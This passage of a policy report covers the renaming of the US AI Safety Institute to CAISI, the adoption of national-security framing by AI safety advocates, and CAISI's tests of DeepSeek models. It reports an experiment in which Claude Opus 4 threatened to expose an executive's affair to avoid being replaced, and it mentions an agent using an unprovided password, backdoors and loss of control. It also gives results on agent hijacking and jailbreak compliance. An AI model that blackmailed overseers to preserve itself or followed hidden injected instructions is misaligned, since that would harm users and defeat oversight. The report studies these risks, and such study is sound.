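The lists suggest that NIST stopped asking for these kinds of expertise. Biometric Update described a stronger change, an instruction to scientists to remove the terms from their objectives. The revision probably affected technical safety research less than the deleted words imply. A red-teamer can still contribute under "test, evaluation, validation and verification", and interpretability is one of the main methods of alignment research. But a researcher who studies biased lending no longer has an obvious place on the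 list. According to *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025), Trump's directive against "ideological bias" had begun to reach government scientists and their partners by April 2025.

In May 2026, NIST also renamed the consortium, removing the words "Safety Institute", and said it would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. Work had evidently slowed or stopped, because in July NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August. NIST restarted a group on chemical and biological security. Another of the six groups has "Bias Effects" in its name and deals with misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning. Its goal is to make language models dependable enough for intelligence analysts, so it does not directly address discrimination against people such as loan applicants.

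NIST also changed what members may say. In 2023 the consortium's stated aim was to promote "trustworthy AI and its responsible use". According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members may now publish one approved statement about their participation, which gives the aim as "innovative and secure development and use of AI". They must send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. NIST repeats most of the founding notice's sentence promising "open and transparent" work on the later page, but omits that phrase.

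### Lutnick's statement, duty by duty

In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had operated for too long "under the guise of national security" and said they would no longer limit innovators. The charge was odd because the institute's tests were voluntary. Lutnick also kept national security as a reason for testing, promising that commercial systems would "remain secure to our national security standards".

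The institute's 2024 strategy had three goals, all of which used the phrase "AI safety". The Department of Commerce summarised them as advancing the science of AI safety, spreading its practices and supporting the institutions around it. In the June 2025 statement, "safety" appears only in the institute's old name.

The statement gives CAISI six duties. The table compares them with the institute's tasks under Biden, which appeared in several announcements, the 2024 strategy and the October 2024 national security memorandum.

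| Area | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company agreements | Voluntary access to major models before and after release | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Kept |
| Other agencies | Chaired a taskforce on national-security testing | Develops and runs tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Kept |
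| Model testing | Risks to national security, public safety and individual rights | Unclassified tests for national-security risks, focusing on "demonstrable risks" | Narrowed |
| Standards | Safety, security and testing | Security guidelines; help for industry with voluntary standards | Narrowed |
| Autonomous behaviour | Tests for autonomous malicious behaviour | Not named | Left open |
| Discrimination | Tests "as appropriate" | Not named | Dropped |
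| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Not named | Dropped from the mission |
| Foreign AI | Not a stated task | Assesses adversaries' systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of competition | Added |
| Work abroad | Shared methods with allies | Opposes "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation; seeks US "dominance" in standards | Added |

CAISI's duty to run unclassified tests continued the division of labour in Biden's memorandum, which had left classified cyber and nuclear tests to other agencies. This may be why the department's examples of demonstrable risks include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons but not nuclear weapons. CAISI's mission also omits work on fake images and video, but that work continued elsewhere in NIST.

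The phrase "demonstrable risks" could be read broadly or narrowly. The department introduced its examples with "such as", so other risks can qualify, but it didn't say what counts as a demonstration or who decides. Requiring that the harm has already happened would exclude most of what people fear about bioweapons and defeat the purpose of testing, which is to find a dangerous capability before anyone uses it. It makes more sense to call a risk demonstrable when testers can produce the dangerous behaviour in an experiment.

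By that standard, an AI agent that logs in with a password nobody gave it would qualify. Testers can leave a password where an agent might find it, assign a routine repair and record what the agent does. CAISI could therefore study some forms of loss of control without changing its mission, but it could also ignore them, since they aren't listed among its duties. A catastrophe involving a system much more capable than today's would be harder to include, because nobody can test such a system yet.

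The department told CAISI to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems. A backdoor is a hidden feature that makes a system misbehave when somebody supplies a secret trigger. Alignment researchers also worry about covert behaviour that arises in training without anyone planting it, which can happen in an American model as easily as in a Chinese one. The statement's introduction refers more broadly to "vulnerabilities and threats" in systems from the United States and abroad, which would give CAISI some grounds to look for such behaviour in American models.

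The new international duties changed the purpose of the centre's work with other countries. NIST (2023) said the institute would share best practices with allies and help them align their tests, whereas Lutnick wanted CAISI to represent American interests against foreign rules. This creates a conflict of interest, because an organisation that argues against regulating American AI has a reason to play down dangerous results from its own tests. The conflict isn't entirely new, since the institute's taskforce was already supposed to maintain American leadership in AI, but that goal doesn't require opposing safety rules, as the new duty sometimes might.

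### Same mission or new priorities?

People at the time disagreed about how much had changed. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that the body's primary role appeared to be "more or less the same". Carson, who in February had feared the institute would be destroyed, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". In ARI's announcement, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Carson pointed to CAISI's focus on security vulnerabilities, model evaluation and risks from both domestic and foreign models. He said lawmakers now had to give it enough resources and authority.

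Paulo Carvao (2025) thought the new name marked "a deeper change in national priorities". Carvao saw two competing visions of AI governance, one that emphasised long-term risks and public accountability and another that put innovation, speed and global competitiveness first. On this view, an institution's name affects how people understand its purpose, even when many of its tasks stay the same.

Carson had a tactical reason to stress continuity. ARI wanted the administration to keep the centre and Congress to fund it, and praising Lutnick's decision could help with both. But the statement supports Carson's view of testing. Carvao is more convincing about the centre's purpose, though the contrast makes the old institute look better than it was, since much of its work already focused on national security by the end of 2024.

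Critics who cared most about discrimination saw CAISI as continuing a longer trend. Tech Policy Press described a decade in which AI efforts went from "ethical" to "trustworthy", "responsible", "safe" and finally "secure". A working group on society and technology had already become one on safety and security. These critics thought the move to "safety" had itself pushed aside some of the public's concerns.

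Later evidence supports parts of both readings. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) gave CAISI five focus areas:

- spreading AI through the American economy;
- shaping international conditions so that other countries adopt American AI;
- tracking competition with China;
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI;
- protecting American AI from adversaries.

Three of the five are about adoption or competition and none mentions harm to the public, which is close to what Carvao predicted. But the same presentation lists tests for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. CAISI still had access to companies' models before and after release, and companies waived their terms of service so that its staff could try to break the safeguards. It also still chaired the national-security taskforce, so Carson was right that this work would continue.

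### The British and international renamings

Britain dropped "safety" first, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. The government said the institute would no longer focus on societal issues such as bias and AI-driven disinformation, Meyer reported. Like the United States, Britain had declined to sign the summit's declaration.

Both governments shifted their institutes' focus away from discrimination and toward security, but they replaced "safety" with different words. Britain named its institute after the risks it would study, while Lutnick named his after standards and innovation and told it to promote American interests abroad. Britain made its change almost four months earlier. The two institutes remained partners, and in March 2026 CAISI had memoranda of understanding with the UK institute and others.

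The international network of government testing bodies also changed its name. Raimondo had announced plans for a network of AI safety institutes in 2024. By February 2026 it was called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, and its members included Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI founded the network in November 2024, seven months before the AI Safety Institute was renamed CAISI.

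The network's renaming is a weaker parallel to the American change. The new name omits both "safety" and "security" and describes technical work that governments can share even if they disagree about regulation. The network's February 2026 publication was also technical, listing agreed practices and open questions for automated tests of AI. But CAISI had political aims for its own participation. It wanted technical practices that would promote innovation, "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence, and it promised to keep advocating for US interests. NIST didn't attribute those aims to the other members.

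### Law, money and leadership

Lutnick could remake the institute easily because Biden had created it by executive action. The consortium's founding notice cites existing laws on NIST's functions, AI standards and research agreements, but many of its priorities came from Biden's Executive Order 14110. When Trump revoked the order, those priorities lost their basis, but NIST kept its legal powers. By May 2026, NIST was justifying the consortium with a 2020 law on AI research, Trump's Executive Order 14179 and the Action Plan.

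Obernolte wanted Congress to write CAISI into law, which would make it harder for a future secretary to close it or change its mission. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that he thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year. That figure was a sponsor's estimate, not an appropriation. Kratsios told lawmakers in January 2026 that CAISI would benefit from more resources. On February 26, bipartisan sponsors in the Senate renewed a bill on AI standards and places to test AI, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

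Leadership was unstable at both the centre and its parent agency. In June 2025, Craig Burkhardt was NIST's acting director, and six of the seven officials on the leadership slide in his *NIST Announcements* (2025) had acting titles too. NIST did not get a permanent director until July 2026, when it announced the confirmation of Arvind Raman, previously dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST, 2026).

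CAISI went through two directors in about three months. Collin Burns left in April 2026 after less than a week (24matins, *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va*, 2026). According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), The Washington Post's sources said that officials had pushed him out because he used to work at Anthropic, which was in conflict with the administration. If so, the administration's dispute with a company that CAISI might test influenced who could run CAISI.

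Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, took over the centre and resigned in July without a public explanation. His departure left it without a permanent head, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Raman became acting director of CAISI two weeks after NIST announced his confirmation as head of NIST, according to Bennet (2026) in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*.

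The centre, by then called CAISSI, still had no permanent leader in November. An Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described it as "tiny" and reported that it had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' version, *AP sources* (2026), reported that the centre's officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

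Even before the renaming, NIST had listed an annual report to the president's national security adviser among the institute's tasks. Unlike an annual report, which delivers results at a fixed time, informal reporting to the White House can let officials influence tests that are still under way. Some results should stay secret, especially if they could help someone build a weapon. But when a centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is withholding dangerous details or findings that are merely inconvenient to the White House or a company.

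## How and why did AI safety advocates adopt the language of national security?

By the time Lutnick took "safety" out of the institute's name, some AI safety advocates had been presenting their concerns as national-security problems for more than a year. Two of the main texts, a report for the State Department and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness", came out in the first half of 2024, while Biden was president. "Superintelligence Strategy" followed in March 2025. The evidence on motive is mixed. Some advocates had worried about security before it was politically useful, while others wrote that they were looking for arguments Republicans would accept. The new wording also changed some proposals. For example, a limit on the computing power anyone may use became a limit on the chips China may buy.

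### The Gladstone report

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who had run an AI start-up, began briefing US officials on the dangers of AI in 2021. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, published in March 2024, they said many officials agreed that the risks were significant but thought another department should handle them. Late in 2021 their company, Gladstone AI, found an office willing to do so in the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which already dealt with chemical, biological and nuclear risks. In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, the bureau invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it handled. Gladstone, which had four people, won the $250,000 contract.

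*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) was written for a weapons office, so it described the risks of AI in terms of weapons. It divided "WMD-like" risks into two kinds: weaponization, in which people use AI for catastrophic attacks, such as biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control. It called both threats to national security, which gave loss of control the same standing as a terrorist plot, even though loss of control involves no human enemy.

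AI safety advocates also borrowed the idea of breakout time from nuclear policy, where it means how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. Harris and colleagues defined an "AI breakout timeline" as the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system equal to the current best. As an example, they described rules meant to keep that time at 18 months for a model as capable as GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions. If chips are harder to get, the time is longer and the government has more warning. Better algorithms shorten it because they let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips.

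The proposals were among the strictest on AI that anyone had put to the US government. Congress would make it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power, perhaps just above what GPT-4 had needed. Developers of somewhat smaller models would need permission from a new federal agency, and the government would urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly punishing violations with jail time. The proposals also included tighter controls on chip exports, funding for alignment research and, eventually, safeguards in international law. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the computing limit.

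The State Department paid for the report but didn't endorse it, and the first page carries a disclaimer. Still, the report shows that in early 2024 people could use the language of national security to argue for licences, criminal penalties and a treaty. Safety advocates recognised it as their own kind of document. In *AI Safety Action Plan*, a post on LessWrong, a forum used by many alignment researchers, a reader who had skimmed the report thought it looked "pretty great".

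### Aschenbrenner's healthy lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns, according to a course page at Aalborg University. On June 4 he released the book-length "Situational Awareness". In it, he predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people, could arrive as soon as 2027 (Kannegieter, 2024). He wrote that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake.

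Aschenbrenner devotes one chapter of *Situational Awareness* to safety. In the chapter summaries reproduced by Bmann Consulting, he calls controlling AI systems much smarter than humans an unsolved but solvable technical problem, and says that failure "could easily be catastrophic". In other chapters, he warns that the AI companies were not on track to protect their secrets and weights from foreign states, and predicts that some form of government AGI project would begin by 2027 or 2028.

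One of the essay's section headings is "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety". Suppose a country is a year ahead of its rivals and finds that its newest system deceives its developers. It can spend six months on the problem and still be ahead. With a two-week lead, its leaders would have to choose between fixing the system and staying ahead. On this reasoning, the theft of model weights is a safety problem as well as a loss of property, because it shortens the lead that gives researchers time to make the system safe.

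The argument also assumes that the leading country will use its lead to improve safety. Governments and companies can also use a lead to get further ahead, and the 2025 Action Plan set no point at which America would be far enough in front to slow down. Kannegieter questioned an earlier step in the argument, the claim that AGI was imminent, and thought it rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

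### "Superintelligence Strategy" and deterrence

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Many leading AI scientists and executives signed it. Less than two years later the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, published a paper, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI. The paper's argument about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, starts from the balance of power between states. The Center for AI Safety summarised the strategy as deterrence, nonproliferation and competition.

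The deterrence part is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks restated and defended it that September with Adam Khoja, a researcher at the center. As Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, set it out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A state that alone has superintelligence could invent new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even be able to defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents.
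2. The likeliest way to get there is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. This could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close.
3. The same process could end in loss of control, because people would be supervising very little while the systems changed very fast.
4. Rival states are therefore in danger whether the project succeeds or fails, and a promise to use superintelligence peacefully won't reassure them.
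5. They can do something about it. Frontier AI depends on enormous data centres that are hard to hide underground, on companies with weak security and on fragile supply chains for chips. A rival can spy on a project, disrupt it with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bomb it.
6. Because each state expects others to sabotage any bid for superintelligence, each has a reason not to make one.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM relies on threats to stop a project before it is finished, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on threats to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

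Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND argued that the threat may not deter anyone, which is probably the most serious objection. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged. If a government thinks sabotage has a 90% chance of working, then by stopping it certainly won't get superintelligence, while by continuing it keeps a 10% chance of dominating the world. Unless the attempt has some other downside, continuing looks better.

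Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a government that continued its project despite the threat would face further problems. It would have to spend heavily on protecting the project, which would leave less for research. Its rivals could escalate step by step, and by ignoring each warning the government would confirm that its intentions were hostile. They add that even if the threat failed to stop the project, it could push the government away from recursion and towards less risky methods.

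The reply works, but it requires a very severe penalty. In the example, the extra penalty has to outweigh a one-in-ten chance of total dominance, and severe penalties between nuclear powers can start wars. Rehman and colleagues also feared that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, and that inspections and agreed warning steps would reduce it. They are right that the danger isn't unique to their plan, but whether the plan reduces it depends on those inspections, which don't yet exist.

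*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which otherwise treats deterrence as promising, points to another difficulty. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain as a deterrent, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. A company can protect its files without moving its data centre into a bunker, but the advice is still awkward for people who also want to prevent the theft of model weights, because much of the network security needed for that also protects against sabotage.

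In the third step of this argument, loss of control gives one state a reason to interfere with another, because a country's careless AI research also concerns its neighbours. Advocates of a treaty had said much the same in the language of shared risk. Hendrycks and his co-authors reached this conclusion by assuming only that states want to survive and don't trust one another.

### How the proposals changed

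An AI policy can serve both safety and national security. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores policies separately on "safety & security", "national security" and three other aims. Separate scores are helpful here because a proposal can keep the same mechanisms while the balance between its aims shifts. The table matches some familiar safety proposals with their security versions.

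| Safety proposal | National-security version | Example from 2024–25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit the computing power used to train models | Control exports of AI chips | Chip Security Act: location checks on advanced chips |
| Keep dangerous model weights from spreading | Stop foreign spies from stealing them | Advanced AI Security Readiness Act: a security playbook from the National Security Agency |
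| Test models for dangerous capabilities | Assess threats to the country | A proposed classified programme of tests |
| Prevent loss of control | Keep AI under American command | The argument that a misaligned system threatens US sovereignty |
| Fund alignment research | Invest in a technological advantage | A share of computing power on federal land for alignment |

The first row shows the largest change. The Gladstone report had called for both a cap on training in the United States and tighter export controls, but the chip bill before Congress in 2025 dealt only with exports. Its sponsors wanted to require location verification for advanced chips and to make companies tell the government when they detected diversion. Smuggling was a real problem. Mark Beall, the third author of the Gladstone report, told Congress that smugglers had moved an estimated 100,000 advanced AI chips into China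 in 2024. But export controls, unlike a cap on training, slow only foreign developers. The worry that a system might escape human control applies as much to systems trained in the United States as to those trained in China.

Export controls can still serve safety indirectly. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted governments to treat AI chips somewhat like fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb. A government that knows where the chips are has some idea of who could train a dangerous model. Gladstone's report suggested tying export licences to technology on the chips that could detect large training runs. Hendrycks and Khoja list location checks among the ways to verify an agreement between rivals. A law written to keep chips from China could therefore put in place some of the technology for verifying a treaty with China.

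*Aligning AI Safety Projects with a Republican Administration*, a strategy post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recast security at AI companies as a way to protect "cutting-edge American IP". That is a good reason to stop a Chinese spy from copying model weights, but not to stop an American company from posting them online, which Gladstone had thought Congress might need to forbid.

The fourth row changes whom an AI system should obey. Staff at AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, argued in *Making a conservative case for alignment* that America must build AGI that stays "reliably under American control and aligned with American interests". They wrote that a misaligned system would "threaten American sovereignty just as much as a Chinese-built one". The technical problem is mostly the same, because keeping a system under American control requires being able to control it at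 all. But the goal is narrower than keeping AI under human control, and people outside the United States have less reason to support it.

Judd Rosenblatt of AE Studio went furthest in restating alignment itself in national security terms. *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* (Rosenblatt, 2025), published two weeks after Vance's Paris speech, argues against the idea of an "alignment tax", the performance a developer gives up to make a model safer. It compares alignment to the F-16 fighter. Military leaders thought the idea of a light aircraft was naive, but the F-16's designers insisted on it, and the plane beat heavier ones. The best example of alignment improving performance was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make models less harmful, and companies adopted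 it because it made them more useful.

Rosenblatt listed ten papers in which methods related to alignment improved performance. In one, researchers trained models to criticise wrong solutions instead of imitating right ones, and got excellent results in mathematics from about 50,000 examples. These papers are good evidence for Rosenblatt's point that safety work doesn't always reduce performance, but weak evidence about loss of control. A model that makes fewer mistakes in mathematics may be no easier to stop, and the research that matters most for stopping it might never improve a product. If the government paid only for alignment work that is, in Rosenblatt's phrase, "capability-friendly", that research would be the first to lose funding.

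### The June 2025 hearing

Three weeks after the institute became CAISI, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. The committee said in its media advisory, *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (House Select Committee on China, 2025), that it would examine how America could outpace authoritarian regimes in an "AI arms race". Loss of control was not part of the announced subject, but it came up within the first few minutes, according to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on China, 2025).

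John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman, opened the hearing by declaring "a new Cold War". Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, also warned of Chinese surveillance and robot dogs with machine guns, then played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight machines that have escaped their control. He said that no AGI, whether American or Chinese, should be released "until we know it is safe", and that he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values. This standard was stricter than any that the three witnesses proposed in their opening statements.

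Beall, by then president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, divided the race with China into two races. The first was for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage, and Beall wanted America to win it through "deregulation and acceleration", with armed forces "twice as lethal at half the cost". The second was towards superintelligence, and Beall described it as "humanity against time" rather than a contest with China, because people might lose control of very advanced systems.

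The distinction let Beall ask a committee on China for things that don't depend on beating China, including a classified government programme to measure the risks of loss of control and weaponization, and a narrow dialogue with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed close. Beall also argued for regulation on competitive grounds. A lax approach to nuclear energy, he said, had perhaps led to an accident and then to rules so heavy that the country lost much of the industry, and sensible federal "guardrails" could prevent the same outcome for AI. These requests were much milder than the licences and criminal penalties in the report Beall had co-written 16 months earlier. The testimony doesn't show whether he had changed his mind or was asking for what seemed possible.

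Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that winning the race was "necessary, but not sufficient" and that "we have to get safety right". He described an experiment in which Anthropic asked its model Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at an invented company and gave it emails implying that an executive would soon replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major AI company behaved similarly in tests, though nobody had seen this in real use. He asked Congress to fund CAISI to test for such behaviour as well as for national-security risks.

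That request would have explicitly tasked CAISI with addressing misbehaving AI agents, which the June mission statement didn't mention. But Clark's argument linking the problem to China was weak. He told the committee, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China", right after giving an example of misbehavior by his own American company's model. If every major developer's models did the same, no country had yet solved the problem. Clark had a stronger case for contrasting the US with China on misuse, where he said Anthropic's tests of DeepSeek's models had found the same dangerous abilities without the safeguards.

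The third witness, Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank, used the same vocabulary to argue for less caution. He warned that America could lose "if we take counsel of our fears" and let China overtake it. He worried that too much of the conversation about AI was about bad things that could happen, which Beall and Clark had spent much of their time discussing.

### What is known about motive

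Officials had made the word "safety" politically risky to use. David Sacks spoke of a "doomer industrial complex", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, and Michael Kratsios complained that international efforts to govern AI "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". An advocate who opened a meeting with either man by talking about extinction would have made a bad impression.

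The names of advocacy groups changed in this period, but they are poor evidence of why advocates changed their language. When the Gladstone report came out in March 2024, Beall launched a political fundraising group called Americans for AI Safety to pass "AI safety legislation" that year. By mid-2025 he worked for a group with "policy" in its name instead of "safety". The Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser leads a group called the Alliance for Secure AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has neither "safety" nor "security" in its name, but "responsible" is part of the vocabulary that NIST dropped from its research agreements. In the ARI statement on CAISI that MacKenzie published, "safety" appears only in the institute's old name, and Brad Carson says that "innovation and security must go hand in hand". A group might write that because it believes it, because it wants to appeal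 to the administration, or both.

The clearest evidence that advocates chose this language deliberately comes from the AE Studio post, published after Trump's election in November 2024. AE Studio's staff wrote that they had been "actively pitching" various frames to Republican lawmakers for months, in case Trump won. One reason was that more than 98% of the alignment researchers and effective altruists in their own survey, the latter being members of a charitable movement that has funded much AI safety work, did not call themselves conservative. The staff reported that examples of weak security at AI companies and worries about Chinese theft "particularly drove home the urgency", and that a huge public research effort on alignment appealed to lawmakers when it was presented as a matter of technological supremacy and national security.

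AE Studio's account is direct testimony about choosing words for an audience, but it is based on impressions from conversations. The company didn't test different wordings of the same proposal on comparable groups of lawmakers. It also had something to gain, because it was asking for government money for neglected approaches to alignment, its own line of work, and its staff disclosed this in a footnote.

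Advocates who chose their words for an audience could also mean what they said. The same post warns readers against "feigning allegiance" and says the movement needs real conservatives, not people who are "kinda pretending". Rosenblatt, who wrote of "us conservatives", asked lawmakers to treat alignment as a strategic investment partly because he thought it was one.

The timing suggests that the Harris brothers, Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks were sincere in using the language of national security, though the record is less clear for Hendrycks. The Harris brothers were briefing officials in 2021, before ChatGPT and under a Democratic president. Aschenbrenner raised security concerns inside OpenAI before publishing anything. His financial interest in people taking his forecasts seriously came later, when he founded an investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion. Hendrycks's Center for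 AI Safety used the language of extinction before it used the language of deterrence, but its 2023 statement already compared AI with nuclear war, and the deterrence argument includes a detailed account of why states would act as it predicts. The proposal would also let China threaten American data centres, which someone who only wanted to sound tough on China would be unlikely to suggest.

Some of the advocates' concerns were already about national security. Biden's documents also treated biological weapons, cyberattacks and stolen model weights as national-security problems, and advocates did not have to reframe them. Deliberate reframing matters most for alignment and loss of control, which do not require a foreign enemy and which the word "security" fits least well.

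### Advocates who refused

Other advocates thought the new language was dangerous. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2024, argues that "Situational Awareness" helps to create the race it describes. If influential people tell governments that national survival depends on reaching superintelligence first, governments will try to get there first, and their rivals will respond. The essay draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who argued that countries failed to remove the existential threats of the 20th century because each treated them as problems of national defence. Sears contrasted this with treating them as threats to humanity as a whole, which would favour cooperation over deterrence.

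The warning is plausible but hard to test. The United States and China were competing over AI well before June 2024, so Aschenbrenner can't have started the race, and a pattern from the nuclear age doesn't show how much one essay intensified the race. Carvão and colleagues describe a more immediate effect at home, where doubts can look unpatriotic and cautious voices lose influence when politicians treat AI as a winner-takes-all race. People's reasons for using the security framing don't tell us whether it helped safety on balance.

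"Superintelligence Strategy" drew a similar complaint. In a forum post with the same title, a critic pointed out that the paper accepts sabotage and even physical attacks as the default state of affairs, yet dismisses a moratorium on AI development as "aspirational, but not a viable plan". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that wary states won't agree to halt unless they can detect and stop cheating, and won't build the means to do so until threats give them a reason. Their critics expect threats to destroy what trust there is. Both sides ultimately want verification, but they disagree about whether hostility is a way to get it.

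Some advocates continued to warn of extinction. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, argued for an international halt. The group PauseAI kept its name, which states its demand.

Geoffrey Miller appealed to American conservatives without adopting the security frame. *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference* describes his case against AGI and superintelligence, and calls stopping their reckless development "a human issue, not a partisan issue". AE Studio had found that supremacy and national security appealed to conservative lawmakers. Miller chose his arguments for the audience just as deliberately, but he drew on other conservative concerns, such as the dignity of work and the sanctity of marriage, which he said superintelligence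 would undermine through mass unemployment and artificial companions.

On April 29, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders brought American and Chinese researchers together to call for international coordination on AI safety, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*. Sanders argued that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries should be able to discuss safety. The Trump administration was also prepared to talk to China about AI, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said such discussions were possible only because the United States was "in the lead".

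## What does the renamed centre actually test?

CAISI's most detailed published results are about Chinese models. Its other public work since June 2025 covers attacks on AI agents and methods of measuring AI, including a study of models that cheat in tests. CAISI also tests leading models for dangerous abilities in cyberattack, chemistry and biology, but it has published few of those results, mostly in reports about Chinese models.

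### The first DeepSeek evaluation

The Action Plan had told CAISI to assess frontier models from China, and the first results came out on September 30, 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, the later R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

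The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in cybersecurity and software engineering. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 74% of Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, while V3.1 solved 40%. Lutnick said the results made it clear that "American AI dominates". That was a fair description of the closed commercial models, but it fits gpt-oss much less well, and gpt-oss was the only American model in the group that anyone could download, as they could DeepSeek's. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, V3.1 outscored gpt-oss on six of eight benchmarks.

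CAISI also found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to reach a similar level on 13 benchmarks. DeepSeek charged low prices per token (a word or piece of a word), but it lost that advantage once CAISI counted retries and tool calls. The result depends heavily on which model V3.1 is compared with. CAISI picked a small American model to match V3.1's abilities and acknowledged the limits of that comparison, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

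The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In an agent hijacking attack, somebody hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read, so that the agent will follow them instead of the user's. In a simulated office, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow the hidden instructions. In one set of these tests, V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of attempts, while the leading American model sent none. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. With it, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

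CAISI wrote its own 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations to test for political slant because, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* pointed out, no standard test existed. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The underlying rates are lower than that ratio may suggest. By Ticong's account, V3.1 went along with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, while the American models did so in 2 to 3%. Because the test covers only Beijing's narratives, it doesn't measure how often American models repeat misleading claims from other sources. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* noted that the American group left out xAI's Grok, a model known for producing misinformation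 and hateful language.

CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's models and ran them on its own machines, so the results don't reflect any filters that DeepSeek applies in its app. That is the right test for a company planning to build a product on the free download, but it is less useful for judging how the DeepSeek chatbot behaves for a person using it on a phone.

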